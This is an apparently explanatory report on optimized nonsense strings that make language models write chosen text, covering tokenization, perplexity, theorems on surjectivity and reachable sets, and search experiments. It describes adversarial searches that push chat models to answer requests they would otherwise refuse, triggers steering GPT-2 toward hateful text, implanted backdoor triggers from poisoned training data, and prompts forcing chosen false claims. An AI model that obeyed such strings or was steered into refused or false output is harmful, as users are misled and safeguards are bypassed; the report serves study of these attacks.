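# Meaningless strings that determine what language models write

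## Tokens, training data and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People usually steer one by typing a question or an instruction in plain language, but some strings that look like noise to a person steer it too. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) chose the sentence "Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer who played as a forward." and ran an automated search for a prompt that would make the open chat model Vicuna-7B produce it. The search found a string that begins "Azchts !ardedrouazy wal Wikipedia ranked autre", and the model replied to it with the chosen sentence, word for word.

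Developers train chat models almost entirely on readable text. Strings like this one are therefore relevant to how models behave when the input is unlike anything in their training data, and to how much of the output such an input can determine. Stating these questions precisely requires some detail about how models process text.

### How a model reads and writes

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Each token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the usual way of making that list, called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters (in practice from bytes, the 256 values in which computers store all text). It finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list as a new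 token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished list, called the vocabulary, holds roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most common English words are one token each, a rarer word may be split into two or three, and random keystrokes are split into many short pieces. Because the list also includes single bytes, any input can be split into tokens, even if it contains words that were not in the sample.

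The model then swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. A stack of processing layers, Jurafsky and Martin put it at 12 to 96 or more, reworks the numbers at each position by mixing in information from the tokens before it. From the result at the last position the model computes a score $u_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

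$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. An exponential is never zero, so (rounding aside) every token keeps some probability after every prompt, and in this weak sense every prompt can lead to every text.

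The decoding rule determines which token the program picks. Chat services usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same prompt gives the same output. Cherepanova and Zou used greedy decoding to keep chance from affecting their results.

In practice, a model set to greedy decoding can produce different texts from the same input. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He reports sending one request to such a model 1,000 times and getting 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM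 Inference* (2025) also identifies the number and version of the graphics processors as causes. In Horace He's test, all 1,000 texts shared the same first 102 tokens, and they were identical throughout when he kept the order of the additions constant. The problem is probably small when the target is one sentence, but a string that works only because of a near tie may fail on another computer.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Developers who want a chat model then train it on requests paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which usually a person has marked the better one. Refusals come from this later training. A chat program also inserts the user's text into a fixed template, which puts the developer's standing instructions first and marks whose turn it is. So even a meaningless string reaches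 a chat model surrounded by familiar text, in a place where a reply normally follows.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

which is the same as the probability of the whole text raised to the power $-1/n$. The averaging matters because any long text, however banal, has a tiny total probability. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as it would be among ten equally likely tokens.

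Conditional perplexity puts a prompt $s$ in front and scores only the target text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x\mid s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid s,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Take the target "Rain fell all night", count each word as one token, and invent some probabilities.

| Token | Probability with no prompt | Probability after prompt $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| fell | 0.1 | 0.8 |
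| all | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| night | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Product | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 2 |

The prompt has made the sentence 625 times as likely, but the model may still fail to produce it. If "through" has a probability of 0.4 after "Rain fell", greedy decoding picks "through" instead of the target token. Another prompt might give every target token a probability of only 0.3 and every other token less. The perplexity would be worse, at 3.3, but greedy decoding would write the sentence exactly. Experimenters therefore also report the exact-match rate, the share of trials in which the output contains the target word for word.

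Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that the large version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a perplexity of 16.4 on Wikipedia text, or 19.4 when each token has less preceding context. Strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 must have an average perplexity of at least 50,257, because no model can predict a random draw better than chance. The perplexities of two models can be safely compared only if both use the same tokenizer, because perplexity is calculated per token.

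### What "out of distribution" can mean

An out-of-distribution input is one very unlike the data a system was trained on. A photograph of a horse is clearly out of distribution for a program trained to read handwritten digits. The term is harder to apply to language models, because their training data includes almost every token but repeats very few long strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different strings of 20 tokens, while Dolma, an open training collection of three trillion tokens, contains fewer than $10^{13}$ strings of that length.

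Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, acknowledge this difficulty and get around it by training a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories with no typing errors, so that typos were new to it. As they raised the share of misspelled words from none to all, the number of distinct features active inside the model (patterns that a second network had learned to pick out) grew by nearly 30%. They then put typos into exam questions for larger models. With errors in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%. They count these questions as out-of-distribution too, which seems doubtful because the web is full of typos and the larger models must have trained on many of them. Their result shows that a few typos can reduce a model's accuracy, whether or not typos are unfamiliar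 to it.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats unfamiliar input as a change of language, subject or task, and reports that performance sometimes falls abruptly when the text moves into highly specialised jargon. This definition is useful for someone applying a general model to hospital notes, but less useful for studying a single peculiar string.

Calling a single string an unfamiliar input could mean that the string never occurred in training, that the model gives it a low probability, or that nothing of its kind occurred in training. Even quite simple strings can meet one of these definitions but not another.

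| Input | Never occurred? | Low probability per token? | Kind absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My aunt keeps a bicycle pump in her piano." | Almost certainly | No | No |
| `dry_days = sum(r == 0 for r in rain)` | Probably | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data |
| Twenty tokens drawn by chance | Almost certainly | Yes | Mostly |

Novelty doesn't work as a test of whether an input is unfamiliar to a model. Models routinely handle new sentences, but the test would group the sentence about the aunt's piano with meaningless strings.

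Low probability is a better test of whether an input is unfamiliar, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute it. But it still misclassifies some inputs. A page that repeats one word a thousand times is very odd, but it would count as mostly familiar because the text becomes highly predictable after the first line or so. A list of winning lottery numbers would count as unfamiliar because its digits are unpredictable, even though such lists are ordinary.

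The absence of a whole kind of text from the training data is closest to what people worry about, but someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Whether the line of code is unfamiliar depends on the collection. According to Jurafsky and Martin, code was filtered out of C4, a well-known web collection, but is included in Dolma, so the same line would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on C4 and routine for a model trained on Dolma. Noise is also hard to classify, because web pages contain checksums, licence keys and garbled files. Strings of twenty tokens that jumble scraps of Finnish, Python and place names are much rarer, but it would be rash to assume they never appear.

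Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on the stage of training. A kind of text may be common in pretraining but missing from the far smaller set of chat examples, so a model could continue it fluently without ever having been trained on when to decline. For meaningless strings, "out of distribution" is therefore most useful when it means that text of that kind is absent from the training data. Perplexity is a rough measure of this, and optimized strings have high perplexity.

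### Strings that are easy to confuse

A random string consists of tokens or characters drawn by chance. A search produces an optimized string by trying many replacements and keeping those that make a chosen output more likely, without changing the model. The two kinds of string can look alike, but the optimized one was selected through a very large number of trials, so its effect is not evidence that a typical random string has any.

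A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that was so rare in training that the model handles it erratically. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) attribute the problem to developers often building the tokenizer from one body of text and training the model on another. Some tokens therefore enter the vocabulary but rarely appear in the training data, so training adjusts their embeddings little or not at all. To confirm a suspected glitch token, Land and Bartolo used repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output any normal token with high probability, and checked whether the suspected token's probability stayed below 1%. Confirmed cases typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Differences between models fit this explanation. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 confirmed cases among 999 candidates, while GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on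 the same data, had 10 among 993.

An implanted trigger works because someone who controls part of the training data has repeatedly paired a string with some behaviour, and the model has learned the pairing as it learns anything else. The string can be gibberish or an everyday word. Optimized strings don't require tampering with the training data, because the search looks for strings that already affect a normally trained model.

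These categories can overlap. If 1% of a vocabulary consists of glitch tokens, a random string of 20 tokens has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Erratic behaviour after random input may therefore come from a single glitch token rather than the string as a whole.

### How strongly a string determines the output

"Determine" can mean three different things. In the weakest sense, a string makes the target text more likely, as in the fall from 10 to 2 above, but the model may still write something else. Every prompt makes some texts more likely, so the size of the increase is what matters.

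A string can also determine the topic of the output without determining its exact wording. Cherepanova and Zou searched for a prompt that would make Vicuna describe *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the pop group Glukoza. With the best string they found, Vicuna described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by a post-hardcore band called Glintshake. This output is a failure under the exact-match rate, but it is still meaningful evidence of control, so they also measured conditional perplexity.

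The strongest claim is that a string determines the exact words a model writes, and whether this is possible depends on where the string appears. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) wanted a short string that would steer GPT-2 towards hateful text whatever the user wrote after it. They judged one fixed output impossible in that setting, because a good model continues the user's words grammatically and different words need different continuations. They therefore aimed for outputs with similar content. This objection does not apply when the string is the user's whole message, as in the case of the footballer.

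### From trigger phrases to whole texts

The early searches looked for odd words that, when added to readable text, would control the label a model gave it. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to improve the accuracy of models that fill in a blank in a sentence. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between a film review and the blank, the model RoBERTa judged the review's sentiment with 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% with a phrase that the researchers had written by hand. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues built on AutoPrompt to find strings that make chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Cherepanova and Zou then used that search to find strings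 that would make models write 800 target sentences, with the optimized string as the entire prompt. Three quarters of the targets were harmless sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and company emails.

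## What mathematics says about whether an input exists for every output

A search for a string that makes a model write the sentence about the footballer can succeed only if such a string exists. When a program draws tokens at random, any prompt can produce any text, because no text has zero probability. With greedy decoding, there may be no prompt that produces a given text. No theorem settles whether one always exists for typed prompts and the models people use. A counting argument limits how many texts typed prompts can produce, and mathematicians have proved theorems about closely related questions, though some of these theorems sound more general than they are.

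### Counting prompts

Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is the size of Vicuna's. Choosing one token takes $\log_2 32{,}000$ bits of information, or about 15, so a prompt of 20 tokens carries about 299 bits. There are $32{,}000^{20}$ such prompts, roughly $10^{90}$. Under greedy decoding each of them produces one output, so they can reach at most $32{,}000^{20}$ outputs between them, whatever the model's training. The number of possible outputs of 25 tokens is $32{,}000^{25}$, and the share that 20-token prompts can reach is therefore at most

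$$\frac{32{,}000^{20}}{32{,}000^{25}}=\frac{1}{32{,}000^{5}}\approx 3\times 10^{-23}.$$

If someone draws 25 tokens uniformly at random, the chance that any 20-token prompt produces them is at most about 3 in $10^{23}$. Including all the shorter prompts barely changes this, because there are comparatively few of them. Random sampling raises the limit only tenfold if an output counts as reachable when some prompt gives it a probability of at least 10%, because no prompt can do that for more than ten outputs of the same length.

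Nearly all of those 25-token outputs are noise, though. Natural text is much more predictable, so singling out one natural text takes fewer bits per token. Suppose it takes 4 bits per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of 16. The large GPT-2 has about that perplexity on Wikipedia. There are then roughly $2^{4n}$ plausible texts of $n$ tokens, so 299 bits are enough to single out one text of about 75 tokens.

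The assumption is reasonable. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to score 925 Reddit stories and got an average of 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. This agrees with Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, since a token is usually three or four characters long. At 3.7 bits per token, the limit would be 81 tokens instead of 75. Neither figure is precise, because Llama's tokenizer is not the one assumed here.

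The counting bound shows that some 25-token outputs have no 20-token prompt, but it doesn't identify which ones, and it rules out nothing once the prompt is as long as the output. It also doesn't show that the 75-token natural texts are reachable. They could all be reachable only if almost every prompt produced a different one of them, and in real models a great many prompts produce duplicates or other text. A model that gave the same output for every prompt would still satisfy the bound. Counting therefore doesn't settle whether one-sentence targets have prompts of similar length.

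### A theorem about freely chosen inputs

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025, revised 2026) proves that the layers of a standard language model are surjective. The theorem is about lists of numbers, not typed text. Normally, each input position holds a token's embedding, which is a list of numbers from a fixed table. Jiang and Haghtalab allow any list of numbers in each position and ask whether the model can then produce any list of numbers as output.

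The proof depends on how the layers are built. Each processing step in a modern model first normalizes its input, then applies some function $f$ to the result, and finally adds the original input back on:

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the list, divides by its spread, then rescales and shifts the result by fixed amounts. The function $f$ may be an attention step, which mixes information between positions, or a small network that works on one position. The theorem requires only that $f$ is continuous. The proof that every output $y$ has an $x$ with $g(x)=y$ goes as follows.

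1. Normalization makes every list roughly the same size, however large it was before. So $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ always stays within a fixed distance of zero, and because $f$ is continuous, $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some finite length $M$.
2. The equation $g(x)=y$ is the same as $x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Write $F(x)$ for the right-hand side. The task is now to find an $x$ that $F$ leaves where it is.
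3. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\|y\|+M$. Let $R=\|y\|+M+1$. Then $F$ sends every point of the ball of radius $R$ around zero to another point of the same ball.
4. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. That point $x^*$ satisfies $x^*=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$, so $g(x^*)=y$.

In one dimension, the function $x+3\sin x$ takes every real value, because it is continuous and never more than 3 away from $x$, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to lists of many numbers.

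The same argument works for a whole sequence of lists. A chain of surjective steps is also surjective, so the result extends from one step to a full stack of layers. It depends mostly on adding the original input $x$ back at the end. Jiang and Haghtalab show that without this addition, attention and the small networks can each fail to be surjective. Designs that normalize after the addition can output only normalized lists, so they cannot produce most lists.

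The proof does not depend on what $f$ computes, so training cannot remove surjectivity. For the same reason, surjectivity is not a sign of ability, since even a program that returns its input unchanged is surjective.

To turn the final list of numbers into a token, the model scores each token by multiplying the final list, number by number, with that token's own list and adding up the products. Greedy decoding picks a token if the final list points far enough in a direction that favours that token over all the others. A token can lack such a direction. For example, if its list is the average of several others, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be strictly the highest. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) looked for such tokens in translation models and found that they rarely occur, and that those that do are mostly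 infrequent tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) includes a proof that lists of just two numbers are enough to let any token score highest, for a vocabulary of any size. If the tokens' lists are points spaced around a circle, for instance, each token scores highest in its own direction.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested this on GPT-2. They used twenty sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which a model from 2019 cannot have been trained on, and twenty-five sequences of 2 to 50 words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For all forty-five, they found input lists that made GPT-2's last layer decode to exactly those words. They conclude that a model's output is weak evidence about its training data if the input was far from normal use. The random sequences also support this, because nobody would expect GPT-2 to have memorised them.

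### Why the theorem does not cover typed prompts

A typed prompt can put only 50,257 different lists of numbers into each position of GPT-2's input, one for each token in the vocabulary. The fixed point that Brouwer's theorem supplies could be anywhere in the ball, and there is no reason to expect it to match one of these lists. Rounding it to the nearest token may change the output completely.

The theorem also concerns the model's output at every position at once. In the GPT-2 demonstration, the input had one freely chosen list for each token of the sentence, and the model's output at each position supplied the corresponding token. Ordinary generation uses only the output at the last position, and after the prompt ends, the model's own tokens become the input, so nobody can choose that input freely. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks that use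 typed prompts.

They also prove a negative result about generating step by step, and it uses the same fact as the positive one. Every processing step adds a bounded amount to the list at each position. Adding up these limits over the whole model gives a number $C$ such that the output at any position is at most a distance $C$ from the input at that position. Now let the model read a prompt and produce a list $b_1$ at the last position, feed $b_1$ back in as the next input, and let $b_2$ be the next output. Then

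$$\|b_2-b_1\|\le C.$$

No prompt can produce a pair of lists further apart than $C$, even if the prompt consists of freely chosen lists, so the two-step process is never surjective. But a network that controls a robot receives a new observation from the outside world before each action. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in this case, for every sequence of actions, there are observations that produce it.

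The negative result is weaker than it looks, because real models feed back the embedding of the token that $b_1$ selected, not $b_1$ itself. If that embedding is $e$, the inequality becomes $\|b_2-e\|\le C$, and whether this leaves every token available as the next one depends on the model. The limit $C$ is a worst case summed over all the layers, so it may exclude nothing of interest. Jiang and Haghtalab call the limitation of their main theorem "arguably reassuring", which seems generous, because the result shows that certain pairs of lists are unreachable but doesn't show this of any text.

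An experiment by Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, indicates which of the two restrictions matters more. They kept generation step by step but allowed one freely chosen list in place of the prompt, and asked how long a text it could encode. Counting gives a limit here too. A list of $d$ numbers, each stored in $b$ bits, can lead to at most

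$$L\le\frac{d\times b}{\log_2|V|}$$

arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$. With 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, $L$ is about 1,931.

Kuratov and colleagues then looked for such lists without changing the models. A single freely chosen list could encode up to 1,568 tokens from a book with Llama-3.1-8B, 512 with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, and 80 with the much weaker Pythia-160M. They counted a text as encoded if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct preceding text each time. A typed token from Llama's vocabulary carries only 17 bits, so it could not encode a comparable amount of arbitrary text. The restriction to real tokens seems to separate typed prompts from the case in the theorem much more than step-by-step generation does.

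Kuratov and colleagues' results also support the counting argument's distinction between noise and natural text. When they used random words instead of books, the longest text that Llama-3.1-8B could recover fell from 1,568 tokens to 792, but the total uncertainty that the list removed was within about 7% of the figure for books. The list was limited by how much information it could supply, and natural text needs less information per token.

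### Different prompts that lead to the same text

A function is surjective if every output has an input, and injective if two different inputs never have the same output. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models are injective in the sense that two different prompts almost certainly leave the model with different lists of numbers at the last position, where it computes the next token. This time the result is about real prompts made of tokens.

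Nikolaou and colleagues treat the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as the variable. For two different prompts, let $h(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their final lists when the parameters are $\theta$. The model consists of very smooth operations, so $h$ is real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the two lists differ. Developers start training from random parameters, which have probability zero of landing on a set with no volume. They also show that training by gradient descent cannot map a region with volume onto such a set. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so with probability one, every two of them have different final lists after training.

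Someone can deliberately build a model that violates the theorem, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have. A list of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can take $2^{32{,}768}$ values. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more 2,000-token prompts than that, so some of those prompts must produce the same list.

Collisions seem to be very rare among the prompts people have tried. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final lists for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found no two the same. They then took the ten prompts whose lists were closest, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no collisions at full precision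 or with the model's internal values rounded to 8 bits, but a small number with them rounded to 4 bits.

The word "invertible" in the title refers to the internal lists. Nikolaou and colleagues used GPT-2's lists at every position to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, and a tenth of those prompts were random tokens. Someone who has only the model's reply has much less information, because decoding discards most of it. Suppose the model gives "Rain" a probability of 0.5 and "Snow" 0.3 after one prompt, and 0.7 and 0.2 after another. The internal lists must differ, but greedy decoding picks "Rain" both times. If the most likely token is also the same at every later step, the two prompts produce the same text.

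With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens but only $32{,}000^{5}$ replies of 5 tokens, an average of about $4\times10^{67}$ prompts for each reply. Almost all strings of 20 tokens look like noise, so if a short reply has anywhere near that many prompts, nearly all of them are meaningless. Some replies may have hardly any prompts or none, because a chat model may well answer most noise with one of a few stock replies. Still, these counts make it unsurprising that a short sentence should have meaningless prompts as well as sensible ones.

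### Reachable sets

Engineers have a branch of mathematics for questions about what an operator can make a system do, called control theory. Its central notion here is the reachable set, the collection of all outcomes that some choice of input can bring about. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, adapted it to language models. Part of the text, $x_0$, is fixed in advance. The operator chooses a control string $u$ of at most $k$ tokens, which goes in front of it. The reachable set is then

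$$R^k(x_0)=\{\,y : \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u|\le k,\ \text{the model continues } u+x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}.$$

The operator may not write $y$ into the text in the model's place. For a chat model, one can treat the developer's template as the fixed text, although some of it comes before the user's string rather than after it.

Bhargava and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every fixed text, the reachable set contains every possible output. The counting bound shows that no model can meet that standard with prompts of limited length, so they also define a statistical version that experiments can measure. Given a collection of fixed texts paired with target outputs, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets lie outside the reachable set for control strings of $k$ tokens.

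Their main theorem gives a condition under which a target is out of reach for a single attention layer. At each position, such a layer outputs a weighted average of lists computed from all the tokens it reads. Some of these come from the fixed text and some from the control string. Suppose the desired output at position $i$ points in a certain direction. The fixed text on its own would generally produce an output with a sideways part, at right angles to that direction, and the control tokens have to cancel it. Each control token can contribute only a limited amount, so $k$ of them can cancel at most $k$ times that amount. The target is unreachable if

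$$\|Y_{\perp}^{i}\|>k\,\gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{key}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{key}}}.$$

The left side is the length of the sideways part when there is no control string. The quantities $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{key}$ and $\sigma_v$ are the largest factors by which the layer's three tables of weights can stretch a list. $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the lengths of the longest control and fixed lists, and $d_{key}$ is the size of the lists that the layer compares when it sets the weights. The total weight, before averaging, that position $i$ gives to the fixed text is $g_i$. If the sideways part had length 10 and $\gamma_i$ were 0.8, twelve control tokens could cancel at most 9.6, so the target would be out of reach. Thirteen tokens could cancel up to 10.4, so the theorem would no longer rule out the target.

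This doesn't conflict with the surjectivity theorem, because Jiang and Haghtalab let every list in the input vary and be as large as necessary, while Bhargava and colleagues fix part of the input and limit the size of the rest.

The attention theorem puts only a weak limit on what a typed string can do to a whole model. It covers one layer, without the additions and small networks that surround it in a real model, and its target is a set of lists, not a text. Because $\alpha$ appears in an exponent, $\gamma_i$ grows very quickly as the weights or embeddings get larger, and the condition may then exclude almost nothing. The theorem does establish that, in that layer, a longer control string can overcome more opposition from the fixed text, up to a limit that grows in proportion to the string's length.

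A few months earlier, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) had reached a much more sweeping conclusion, that a well-trained chat model is controllable. But it restricted the claim to "meaningful sentences", defined as texts that can be made by combining, cutting up and completing pieces of sentences found on the internet. A model is well-trained if every sentence it produces with more than some minimum probability is meaningful. It is controllable if, for each meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model almost certain to produce it.

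The restriction has a practical motive, since nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish and a good model should rarely write them. It also excludes the meaningless strings that this report began with. According to Soatto and colleagues, a model that receives gibberish "operates out of distribution, which does not allow predicting the reachable set". Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction makes the results hard to use, and they keep meaningless strings in both the inputs and the outputs.

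Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that they have not specified how long a piece of a sentence must be. If single tokens counted, every sequence would be meaningful and the restriction would exclude nothing. They also postulate the crucial step, that a well-trained model has an input leading to each meaningful sentence. They prove that control follows under certain conditions, but whether a given model meets those conditions is an empirical question.

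More recent work in this tradition estimates reachable sets by sampling. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a study from Apple, treat a conversation as the system and the user's messages as the control. They measure some property of the reply, such as how formal it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into $N$ bins. If messages come from a fixed distribution, then

$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

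samples are enough to hit every bin that has a probability of at least $p$, with confidence $1-\delta$. For ten bins, $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 104 samples. The guarantee needs no knowledge of how the model works, which makes the method useful for testing ordinary use.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories of a given formality and corrected them over five turns. Without examples in the request, none of the models could be steered across the whole scale. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites the result for Gemma3-4B and describes most of the output range as provably unreachable. But the result covers only messages that follow the experiment's fixed template, and the method ignores any outcome rarer than $p$. An optimized string is a one-in-a-trillion input or rarer, so sampling ordinary messages would never reveal what it can do. Cheng and colleagues warn that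 their guarantees do not carry over to a different distribution of inputs, and they checked separately that some input could produce the formality scores they asked for.

### Existing and being findable

A proof that every text has a prompt would not identify the prompt. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to compute it, and Jiang and Haghtalab stress that surjectivity means only that an input exists for every output.

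One could settle the question for very short prompts by trying them all. The table assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a computer that tests a million prompts per second.

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | $1.0\times10^{9}$ | 17 minutes |
| 3 tokens | $3.3\times10^{13}$ | 1 year |
| 4 tokens | $1.0\times10^{18}$ | 33,000 years |
| 5 tokens | $3.4\times10^{22}$ | 1.1 billion years |
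| 20 tokens | $1.3\times10^{90}$ | $4\times10^{76}$ years |

Any practical search beyond three or four tokens can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and has to choose which ones carefully. This is relatively easy with freely chosen lists of numbers, because one can change a number slightly, check whether the output has moved in the right direction, and repeat. That is probably why Jiang and Haghtalab succeeded in all forty-five of their attempts. Tokens don't allow small changes. Replacing one token with another changes the input abruptly, and the effect is hard to predict without running the model.

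Jiang and Haghtalab accept that finding an input may be intractable in the worst case, but they don't think this should reassure developers much. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in many cases, and someone trying to misuse a model needs to succeed only once.

A more solid limitation is that the searcher has to know the target text beforehand. Someone who finds a string that makes a model write a particular sentence about Marouane Chamakh learns nothing new about him. The exception, which Jiang and Haghtalab also discuss, is a string that determines only the opening of a reply. The model then writes the rest, which may contain things the searcher didn't know.

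If a search finds a string, running the model on it once proves that the target is reachable. A failed search doesn't prove that the target is unreachable, because the search may have missed a string that works. Bhargava and colleagues report that control strings of up to ten tokens reached the true next token of Wikipedia passages in over 97% of trials. That figure is therefore a lower limit, and nobody knows how many of the remaining tokens have a control string that the search failed to find.

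## Experiments that search for a string producing a chosen text

These experiments repeatedly change the tokens of a prompt to make the model more likely to write a chosen text. The search may miss strings that work, so its success rate is a lower limit on how often such a string exists.

### Single tokens

The easiest target is a single token. Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and looked for a control string of at most ten tokens to put in front of each. The string had to make a chosen token the most likely next token after the passage. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three open models from 2023.

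Their success rate of over 97% for every model was for the token that really came next in Wikipedia. This is a fairly easy test, because a competent model often ranks the true next token first or nearly first without any help. They then took 25 passages and tried to reach each of the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely, for 1,875 targets in all. The success rate was still at least 85% for every model.

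In the hardest test, Bhargava and colleagues drew target tokens evenly from the model's whole ranking, from most likely to least likely. The success rate for Falcon-7b was 46%, compared with 97% and 89% in the two easier tests. Among the tokens they did reach, the unlikely ones did not need longer strings than the likely ones. Adding four or fewer tokens made some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the model's top choice.

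The search accepted any tokens that worked, so these strings need not be meaningless, and sometimes an ordinary word may have been enough. The results therefore measure how easily a little added text can change the next token, whether or not that text makes sense.

Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so there are about $65{,}000^{10}$ strings of ten tokens and only 65,000 possible outputs. A shortage of strings therefore does not explain why the search failed for 54% of the targets. Either the search missed a string that works, or no string works for that passage and model.

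Probably only a few tokens cannot be produced by any input. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) adjusted the input embeddings of Vicuna-7B freely, without restricting them to real tokens, and got the model to produce 99.86% of its 32,000 tokens. The 45 or so that failed were rarely used. The comparison with Falcon is loose, because Vicuna is a different model and there was no Wikipedia passage to overcome.

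### Chosen false statements

A high success rate for single tokens does not imply a high success rate for sentences. If a search had a 97% chance of finding a string that produces each token of a 20-token sentence, independently and with a different string for each token, it would have only a 54% chance of succeeding for all 20. Searching for a string that produces the whole sentence is harder still, because the same string has to work for every token.

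Yao and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a chat model give a chosen false answer. They created the false answers by swapping the subject, verb or object in correct answers to common-sense questions, which gave targets such as "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller." People judged whether the model's reply had the intended meaning, so its wording could differ from the target's. When the search started from random tokens and produced nonsense prompts, it succeeded for 81% of the statements with Vicuna-7B and 31% with LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When it started from the real question and replaced only some of the tokens, the rates were 92% and 54%.

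These figures are imprecise. All the percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the test set probably had only 26 statements. In that case 31% means 8 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 50%.

In one failed search, the chosen text was apparently the false claim that the South Pole divides the Earth into its Northern and Southern Hemispheres. Vicuna instead wrote, correctly, that the South Pole is at 90 degrees south, so the string had determined the subject of the reply but not the claim. Most searches on Vicuna did produce the chosen false claim, and it is hard to explain those successes as memorisation, because sentences that name Barry Diller as the founder of Apple must be very rare in training data.

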